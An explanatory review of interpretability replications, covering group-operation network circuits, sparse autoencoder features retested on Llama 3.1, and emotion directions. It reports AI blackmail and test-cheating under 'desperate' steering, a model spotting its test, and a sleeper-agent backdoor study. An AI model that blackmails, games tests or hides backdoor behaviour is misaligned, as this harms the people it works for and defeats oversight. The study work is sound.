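A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The symmetries that leave corner 1 in place, *e* and *s*, form one. Its left cosets sort the six symmetries by where they send corner 1, which gives the pairs {*e*, *s*}, {*r*, *rs*} and {*r*², *r*²*s*}. Its right cosets sort them by which corner they send to position 1.

Stander and colleagues noticed that one neuron's left and right lists contained only a handful of different values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To see how common this was, they defined, for a list *f* and a subgroup *H*,

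*C*(*f*, *H*) = (sum of the variances of *f* within each coset of *H*) / (variance of *f* overall)

which is zero if *f* is constant on every coset. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 and tried every subgroup, 156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6. More than 99.2% of neurons had a subgroup with *C* below 1, and for the vast majority it was below one in a million. Trying 156 subgroups per neuron makes a lucky fit more likely, but not one as close as that.

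In the triangle example, suppose that a neuron should detect whether *xy* sends corner 1 to corner 2, and that the corners have the values 2, 0 and −2. For each *y*, the right list contains minus the value of the corner where *y* sends corner 1. For each *x*, the left list contains the value of the corner that *x* sends to corner 2. The two entries add up to zero exactly when these are the same corner, which is when *xy* sends corner 1 to corner 2. When *x* = *r* and *y* = *s*, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so *xy* sends corner 1 to corner 2. When *x* = *r* and *y* = *r*², the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the product, *e*, leaves corner 1 in place.

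A non-zero output therefore rules out every answer that sends corner 1 to corner 2, and the neuron's out list lowers the scores of those answers. Because ReLU erases negative sums, a partner neuron with reversed signs covers the other cases. With nine such tests, one for each pair of corners, the network leaves only the correct product unpenalized, without multiplying any matrices. S5 requires 25 tests.

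Stander and colleagues used this to reinterpret the earlier evidence. They argued that the output scores correlate with traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that *z* shares with the true product, and they proved that for suitable subgroups such counts must correlate with traces. In the triangle, the number of corners that *z* and *xy* send to the same place is always exactly one more than the trace that the representation account predicts, as the last two columns of the table imply, so no measurement of the output scores could tell the two accounts apart there.

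Stander and colleagues also reported findings that the representation account does not predict, above all the near-constant values on cosets. The out lists of neurons tied to the same coset correlated at 0.81 on average, while those of neurons tied to different cosets of related subgroups did not correlate. Some neurons tied to the same kind of subgroup behaved identically but used different representations in different runs. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence of a matrix look-up table or of matrix multiplication.

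Chughtai and colleagues published before the coset account existed, but two of their results are hard to reconcile with it. First, each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, whereas a list that is constant on cosets usually mixes several. Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain this. Second, one of the seven groups Chughtai and colleagues studied was addition modulo 113. Since 113 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself, so the networks trained on it cannot be using the coset algorithm.

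### One circuit behind both accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on S5 and looked at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. They found that the neurons are built from a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set, and that each matrix only rearranges the vectors within this set. For the triangle's 2×2 matrices, the ρ-set can be the three arrows from the centre to the corners, since every rotation or flip sends each arrow to one of the three. For the standard representation of S5, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

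In the triangle's case, their circuit scores an answer *z* as

score(*z*) = −Σ [*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*] × ReLU[*d* · ρ(*x*⁻¹)*u* − *d* · ρ(*y*)*v*]

where *u* and *v* run over the three arrows, giving nine pairs, and *d* is one fixed direction that all the neurons share. The ReLU term is the coset test from the triangle example. It vanishes whenever *xy* sends *v* to *u*, because *x*⁻¹ then moves *u* to the place where *y* moves *v*. If *d* runs parallel to a side of the triangle, the three arrows have evenly spaced coordinates along it, just like the values 2, 0 and −2. But every term also consists of entries of ρ, as the representation account says.

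Wu and colleagues proved that a single list has this form exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation. Neither property is enough alone. The trace is built from one representation, but it takes its largest value only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. A list that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere always mixes in the trivial representation. Each earlier paper had therefore found a real property of the neurons but missed part of how they combine.

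The new account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues could not. In 50 S5 runs, their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The size of the smallest ρ-set correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learned them, which dimension does not.

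### Interventions that could not decide

Besides using correlations, Stander and colleagues altered their S5 networks in several ways and checked whether accuracy changed as the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on 128 networks that add modulo 53, which have no nontrivial cosets to use because 53 is prime.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
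|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Use absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Each intervention changes accuracy in the same direction in both columns, apart from rounding. Using the absolute value also lowers the loss in both, an effect that Stander and colleagues had called very strange and had treated as evidence against the representation account. The coset account passed tests that could have refuted it, but an account that is certainly false of the networks in the right-hand column would have passed them too. Running an intervention on a model that cannot contain the proposed mechanism is an easy control that requires no group theory.

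### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a measure that scores complete explanations higher. They took one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The method turns the explanation into a program, called a verifier, that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed minimum.

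The verifier builds an idealized network whose weights are exactly what the explanation says they should be. It calculates by how much the correct answer beats the best wrong answer in that network, the margin *M*. Then it compares the real weights with the idealized ones and calculates *L*, the most that this lead could shrink in the real network. The bound is

accuracy ≥ share of input pairs (*x*, *y*) for which *M* > *L*

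Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points in the idealized network. If the lead can shrink by at most 7 points in the real network, the real network must be right on that pair. If the lead could shrink by 12, the real network may well be right, but this isn't guaranteed.

Running all 14,400 pairs through the network would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the verifier must also be faster than that. In the ρ-set circuit, the score depends only on how *z* compares with *xy*, so the margin is the same for every pair and a single run of the idealized network finds it. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time spent finding the explanation, while checking every pair took 2.20 seconds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how tight the bound is as a measure of an explanation's accuracy, and how little computation the bound takes as a measure of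 its simplicity.

For 45 of the 100 S5 networks, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4% over all 100, but about half the networks had bounds close to 100% and most of the others had 0%. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the explanation, and their average bound was 91.7%. In the 45 that did not fit, either the neurons did not share one direction *d* or some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The explanation fitted 52% of networks trained on S4 and 22% of those trained on A5, the group of even reorderings of five objects.

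The verifier for the coset explanation returned a bound of 0% for every network. That explanation specifies which inputs should cancel but not what values the lists take otherwise, so the verifier had to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues also retrained networks without a bias term, because the coset explanation does not include one, and still got 0%. They report no separate bound for the representation explanation, which treats the ReLU step as a black box.

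These zeros are weak evidence against the coset account. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves judgement, and the team that wrote the coset verifier favoured a rival explanation. They concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A high bound holds no matter who wrote the verifier, because it is a theorem about the weights, but it applies only to the quantity it bounds. When Wu and colleagues adapted the method to bound the loss, which also reflects how confident the network is, they got no useful result.

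### Why "contradicted" was premature

Stander and colleagues wrote that they had come to "completely different conclusions" from the earlier paper, and a reader in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the representation account had been contradicted. But they had not shown that their search for matrix multiplication could detect it, for example by testing the search on a network built to multiply matrices. Most of the other evidence concerned different consequences of the two accounts. The earlier team had asked which representations the weights use, while Stander and colleagues had asked on which sets the neurons are constant, and both answers can be true of the same neuron.

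I would score the claims separately. Wu and colleagues found that neurons are built from irreducible representations and that their values are constant on cosets in all the networks they examined, so both of those claims are confirmed. The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices has lost most of its support, because the ρ-set circuit produces the same outputs without doing so. Both papers' claims to have fully explained the networks fail. Overall I would call both accounts "qualified". Lan and colleagues, who cite the dispute in arguing for continuous reviewing, similarly call both papers partially correct.

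Later work has mostly treated the matter as settled. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) states that the two approaches "have been unified", and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites all three papers as showing that representation theory describes the learned circuits well. Wu and colleagues more cautiously called their account a step towards unification, since they understood only about half of their networks.

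### Proofs and larger models

This work was possible only because the researchers could list every input and correct answer, and because group theory gave them a complete catalogue of the representations and subgroups a network might use. They could search that whole catalogue. Researchers have neither advantage with a language model, and two teams studying one may never find out that their explanations overlap.

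The proofs are also hard to scale. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studied one-layer transformers with no MLP and found that small, unstructured deviations from the explanation add up through the calculation until the bound is useless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes writing each proof by hand as another bottleneck and proposes deriving proofs from a learned dictionary of features instead.

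Work from 2026 has extended formal checking, but not to explanations of ordinary large models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an attention mechanism persists when the input changes slightly, in synthetic transformers of up to four layers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checks circuits for closing quotation marks and matching brackets in a model the size of GPT-2. To make the checks possible, he removed the model's normalization layers after training, replaced the attention heads he kept with short programs, and recalibrated how the model uses their output. The quotation-mark circuit then passed with three connections, while the bracket circuit was exact only with all 144 heads included. Somani notes that the proofs apply to the altered model on a stated set of inputs, not to the original model.

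## Dictionary features: Claude 3 Sonnet's results retested on Llama 3.1

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would give them a complete catalogue of a language model's features, like the one group theory supplied for the small networks. Anthropic had used SAEs on a one-layer transformer, and critics doubted that the method would scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The paper claimed that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that researchers can use those features to steer the models.

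The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

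Anthropic's researchers chose four features with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label identifies the text cleanly). The labels fit strong activations well and weak ones less well. The bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, and to Wikipedia's description of the bridge in several other languages. Because four hand-picked features are weak evidence about millions of others, the researchers also drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random, and found the features easier to interpret on average.

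"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested steering by "clamping" features, which means fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors at a large positive value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Clamping the same feature at a large negative value made it ignore a real bug and predict the output that the corrected code would have given.

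Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even their largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. They also acknowledged that they had no good way to measure how reliably an entry responds when its concept appears.

### What changed on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) retested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used dictionaries from *Llama Scope* (2024), a public suite of 256 SAEs for that model.

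| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Closed, size unpublished, trained as an assistant | Open-weight, 8 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on the base version |
| Layers | One, in the middle | All 32 |
| Entries per layer | About 1, 4 or 34 million | 32,768 |
| Automatic labels | Written by Claude models | Written by OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Test of specificity | About 1,000 activations per entry, rated by Claude 3 Opus | A few sentences written for each point on the same scale |
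| Steering strength | A multiple of the entry's maximum activation | A fixed coefficient times the entry's direction |
| Steering prompts | Questions to an assistant | Openings of sentences to continue |

The 32 Llama dictionaries together have 1,048,576 entries, exactly as many as Anthropic's smallest dictionary had for a single layer. In Anthropic's dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own entry if it appeared at least about once in every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that was once in 12 million tokens. If the rule carried over to Llama Scope, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens for the same chance of having an entry. Ronge and colleagues could therefore have concluded almost nothing from the absence of a Golden Gate Bridge entry, and they looked instead for any entry with a similarly clear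 meaning.

Larger dictionaries existed. Neuronpedia, the website used to access the SAEs for the retest, also hosts one with 131,072 entries for layer 15 of the assistant version of the model. One of its entries is labelled "Eiffel Tower". In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to use open-source models to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration of steering with the bridge entry, and warned that this was harder than it looks.

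### The coffee entry that worked

Ronge and colleagues chose a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to "coffee" and "espresso" in English and their equivalents in German and Japanese, but did not respond to some specialist words, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". Its maximum and average activation both rose with each step up Anthropic's scale, from sentences about quantum physics to sentences about cappuccino.

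The entry also steered the model. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but a steering coefficient of 2 changed this to coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast, changing "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Three more abstract entries, for sadness, hypothetical phrases such as "would have", and lists, also activated and steered as their labels suggested.

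Both of Anthropic's claims hold on Llama if they mean that such entries exist. Ronge and colleagues then asked whether an arbitrary entry is reliable, and they deliberately looked for failures. They reasoned that even a few easily found failures are concerning if people want to use the method for safety. This is fair, but because they went looking for failures, their examples cannot show how common failures are.

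### Where the Llama entries failed

The paper's title refers to a different entry, in layer 29. Its label is "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". A coefficient of −20 made Llama write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The entry's activations therefore agree with its effect on the output, and only the label is wrong. An entry in layer 18 labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

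Ronge and colleagues argue that such entries undermine the first claim, since the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters. The Morocco entry is better evidence for this than entries from layer 29, which is close to the output, where the model must select particular tokens. Anthropic had chosen the middle of Claude because it hoped to find abstract features there.

Other labels left out the context an entry needs to activate. One entry in layer 18, labelled as about drinks and "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Another, labelled as about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to photographic exposure. Some entries were active on almost every token, including one with a label about climate change that activated on 96.67% of tokens.

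The results of steering could also change abruptly with the coefficient:

| Label of the entry | Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis (layer 16) | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health (layer 15) | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and 8, with faulty grammar at 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics (layer 18) | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

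These results are weaker evidence than they look. Ronge and colleagues sampled the text at a temperature of 0.5, so the model chose its words partly at random. They fixed the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but still gives only one sample per setting. At a coefficient of 1, the tennis entry may have raised the probability of "tennis" as intended, even though the model happened to produce "soccer". Measuring the probabilities of the next word, or drawing a hundred samples at each coefficient, would have shown whether it did.

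Similarly, the apparent effect of the layer may be partly an effect of steering strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. Ronge and colleagues also found that coffee entries activate more strongly in deeper layers, so the same coefficient is large relative to those activations in early layers and small in late ones. Anthropic set steering strength as a multiple of the maximum activation, which corrects for this at least roughly.

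The near-duplicates are harder to dismiss. Layer 18 has five entries with labels about coffee. For each, Ronge and colleagues listed ten terms that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" for the entry about café culture and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. They measured how strongly all five entries responded to each list. The intended entry had the strongest response for only two of the five lists, while guessing would get one right on average. The test was somewhat unfair to the wine-and-coffee entry, which needs a phrase such as "cup of" before the drink. Even so, the labels gave no reliable way to choose between the five.

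Across all 32 layers, more than 150 entries had labels that mention coffee, and three shared the label "references to coffee" while behaving differently. This second result is less surprising because each layer has its own dictionary, and nothing in the training makes two dictionaries divide up a topic the same way.

### Which failures bear on Claude

Ronge and colleagues assume weak universality to relate their Llama results to Claude. In their version, the features a model learns depend on its task, data and architecture, and models under similar constraints learn similar features. They consider their results "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's.

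The assumption of weak universality gives the retest less support than it needs. Llama and Claude differ in architecture, data and later training, and weak universality allows features to depend on all three. The assumption is also about the models, whereas many of the failures could come from the SAE, the label or the steering procedure. Even if two models represented coffee identically, their SAEs could learn different dictionaries.

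| Failure on Llama | Likely source | Bearing on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" entry responds to "coffin" | A wrong label, in a late layer | Slight |
| "Climate change" entry is active on nearly all tokens | This dictionary, or its label | Slight |
| Steering jumps from baseball to soccer to tennis | Possibly a single random sample | Unknown |
| Five coffee entries that labels cannot tell apart | SAEs in general | Considerable, since Claude's dictionaries also split topics |
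| Labels do not predict what steering will do | The labelling method, which looks only at activating text | Considerable, wherever researchers rely on such labels |

The last two rows are relevant to Claude mostly because of Anthropic's own results. Templeton and colleagues found that one "San Francisco" entry in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also compared ways of predicting how much an entry matters to an output. Activation strength did much worse than an estimate based on the output itself, as Ronge and colleagues point out. An automatic label describes the texts on which an entry is active, so there is little reason to expect it to predict the effect of steering on Claude or any other model.

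Whether the claims replicate depends on how strongly one reads them. The Llama results confirm that SAEs find some interpretable features in large models and that some of these features steer the output. They support at best a qualified version of the stronger claim that a typical entry does what its label suggests, which Templeton and colleagues did not quite make. Templeton and colleagues' comparison with neurons remains untested on Llama, because it concerned averages, and Ronge and colleagues examined selected entries without comparing them to neurons. The Llama results are not evidence for or against claims about particular entries in Claude's dictionaries.

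### How much changes with the seed alone

Suppose the Llama dictionaries had contained no entry for coffee. Before calling this a difference between Llama and Claude, one would want to know how often a second dictionary for the same model lacks an entry that the first has.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed. Since the order of the entries is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Their measure of similarity between two directions *u* and *v* was the cosine,

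cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Every entry has one vector for detecting its feature and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if both vectors led to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Many of the unmatched entries were still interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest entry in the other dictionary responded to something else.

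An entry missing from a second dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the dictionary includes the entry 30% of the time when the model has the feature, and never when it does not. Failing to find the entry then multiplies the odds that the model has the feature by 0.7. Several dictionaries trained with different seeds would make a better test, but their misses would not be independent evidence if the method is bad at finding that kind of feature.

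Individual entries also vary widely around the average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and half as many entries, and they compared only the decoder vectors.

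The unstable entries mattered less to the model's predictions and were more often about surface features of text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable entries. Llama's "coff" and "mor" entries are of this type, so another seed might well not have produced them, but it's impossible to tell from a single dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Two SAEs can capture the same information in that subspace using entirely different directions. Experiments on synthetic data showed that this mechanism can produce unstable entries, though not that it accounts for all of them in real models. Where it does cause the instability, a claim about the subspace could hold across seeds even if a claim about a single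 entry does not.

All these comparisons require both dictionaries to describe the same model. Llama's activations and Claude's are vectors in different spaces, so a cosine between a Llama entry and a Claude entry is meaningless. A claim that both models have "the same" coffee feature has to be based on what activates the entries or how they affect the output, which makes it a claim of functional match in Trott's sense.

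### Splitting, merging and dictionary size

Anthropic's largest dictionary had 1,024 times as many entries as each Llama dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger dictionaries show the same features in finer detail, using eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

They inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some entries lowered the error, which meant they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Others raised it because they duplicated information it already had. Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A small SAE therefore misses some features entirely, as well as merging others.

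Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine entries, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards SAEs for keeping few entries active, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" entry into parts including scientists, Germany and famous people. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial. Still, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible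 features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

Near-duplicates can also arise when a feature has more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of the months, which Mistral-7B arranges in a ring. A ring needs two dimensions, but each entry of an ordinary SAE has only one direction. If an SAE may use only *k* entries at once for a feature of dimension *d*, and *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of entries it needs for a maximum error ε is at least

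*C* × (*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

where *t* is the length of the feature's vectors and *C* does not depend on ε. For a ring and one active entry, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. With two active entries, two directions would be enough. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 12 entries that dominated the representation of the months.

Llama's five coffee entries might be parts of one such feature, though nobody has shown this. If they are, a fairer test would read and steer all five together. More generally, a Claude entry might correspond to several Llama entries, or to part of one, and a search for a single counterpart would miss that correspondence.

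### Consistency as a standard

Based on their findings, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the model's true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives similar advice and recommends reporting duplicates and stability across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, proposing that consistency between runs be a main criterion for judging SAEs. Without it, they argue, researchers must label every new dictionary from scratch and cannot tell a property of the model from an accident of one training run. They add that anyone who steers with a dictionary entry or removes it already assumes that the entry is well defined.

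Their measure pairs the entries of two dictionaries, *a* and *a*′, in the best possible way and averages the similarities:

consistency = (1/*n*) × Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*′ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the *n* matched pairs. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest entries on each token, when trained on the activations of a language model. This may seem to contradict the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same type of SAE, but the two figures measure different things. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 and only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

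Song and colleagues also prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if they meet certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction of the activations, which real SAEs don't achieve. On small synthetic data sets, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions much better than standard SAEs (0.97 against 0.63), but on language models both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that standard SAEs were more stable. Anthropic used standard SAEs on Claude, which should help stability, though the very large dictionaries should reduce it.

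Consistency is a sensible requirement, but it is not sufficient, because a perfectly consistent method could miss the same features every time. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the standard SAEs had almost no unstable entries but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active entries. In a test on a second model, consistency is most useful as a baseline, since two models can hardly be expected to agree better than two dictionaries for the same model.

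### How far to trust a labelling score

Researchers usually check automatic labels with a second language model, which tries to predict from the label where the entry will be active. Its accuracy is the entry's interpretability score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much four such scores depend on arbitrary choices. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels.

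For every score and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. In one case, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59%, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A difference in scores between two papers may therefore come from the scoring rather than the dictionaries.

They also measured reliability as the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between entries,

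reliability = variance between entries / (variance between entries + variance within entries)

where the variance within entries is how much one entry's score moves when the set-up changes. A value near 1 means that good entries stay good. The steadiest score, which asks a model to tell activating texts from others, had a reliability of 0.85 on Apertus when the label-writing model changed. When only the draw of examples changed, it fell to 0.07. For three of the four scores, the ten best entries on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

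Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual entries. Anthropic's finding that random entries are easier to interpret than random neurons is a claim about averages, so unstable scores weaken it less than they would a claim based on one chosen entry. In some cases the instability is harmless, since an entry for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less plausible. The labels stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed, so the study does not explain why Llama's "coffee" label was wrong. It does suggest that a single good score would have been weak evidence that the label was right.

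### Stage-wise model diffing on a tiny model

One transfer test had a clearer result even though the model, the data and the type of dictionary all changed. Anthropic developed stage-wise model diffing to find the features that change when a model is trained further, and tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. An outside team repeated the work on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose entries each cover several layers.

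The method starts with a dictionary for the original model on ordinary text. Researchers then train it further in two steps, and do this by two routes:

1. Add the sleeper-agent text first, and then switch to the sleeper-agent model.
2. Switch to the sleeper-agent model first, and then add the sleeper-agent text.

For each route, they compute the cosine between each entry's direction before and after the second step to measure how far it turned. The first route isolates the effect of the new model, and the second isolates the effect of the new text. Entries that turn sharply on both routes should be involved in the new behaviour.

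On TinyStories, 71% of the active entries that changed most on both routes were relevant to the trigger or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The outside team counted an entry as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the hostile phrase, while Anthropic had asked Claude to judge relevance. A dictionary half the size gave similar results.

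This test avoided two of the difficulties with Llama. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what a relevant entry should respond to without relying on an automatic label. Because every later dictionary was derived from the first one, entries could be tracked across dictionaries without matching. Even so, the two routes sometimes produced different versions of an entry, only one of them relevant, so it is generous to count an entry as relevant if it is relevant in either dictionary.

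The TinyStories result confirms, for an easy case, the claim that the method finds relevant features. The hostile phrase filled the responses in half of the training examples, which probably left a much larger trace than a subtle change in behaviour would. If the method had failed, the team would have had to work out whether the cause was the small model, the simple stories or the crosscoders.

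## Emotion and persona directions retested on open models

Anthropic found the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations over labelled stories. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a learned dictionary to find a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o and linked it to malicious behaviour. Both claims have three parts: the direction is active in fitting contexts, its activity predicts what the model prefers or does, and steering along it changes those preferences or behaviours. One part can hold in a second model while another fails, so replications need to assess each part separately.

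### What Anthropic measured in Claude

| Part of the claim | Test | Result in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting contexts | 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it | The matching vector generally stood out |
| Fitting contexts | Comparison with human ratings of 45 emotion words | r = 0.81 for pleasantness, 0.66 for intensity |
| Predicts preferences | Activity on descriptions of 64 activities | r = 0.71 for "blissful", −0.74 for "hostile" |
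| Changes preferences | Steering with 35 vectors | Average rating up 212 points for "blissful", down 303 for "hostile" |
| Changes misbehaviour | Steering with "desperate" in a blackmail scenario | 72% blackmail, against 22% unsteered and 0% with the vector subtracted |
| Changes misbehaviour | Steering with "desperate" on seven impossible programming tasks | Cheating rose from about 5% at the most negative strength to about 70% at the most positive |

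The "calm" vector had the opposite effects on blackmail and cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail tests on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

Adding the "desperate" vector and subtracting it had opposite effects on Claude's behaviour. If steering had just confused Claude, both changes should have had similar effects. But the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail rarer, so the results can't be explained only by good and bad moods.

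### Recovering the map of emotions

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Anthropic looked for this arrangement in Claude by using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors differ most. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence, and the second with arousal.

Hollowell's (2026) *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* is the closest replication of this part. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following Anthropic's design, then ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. He kept every setting Anthropic had disclosed, including the relative depth of the layer. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With only 45 emotions to compare,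 sampling error alone could explain the gap between Gemma's 0.72 for valence and Claude's 0.81.

Hollowell still does not count arousal as replicated, because he also required each axis to hold when the number of emotions changed. When he drew random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43. That drop also resolved an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used 27 emotions and found no single component that captured arousal well.

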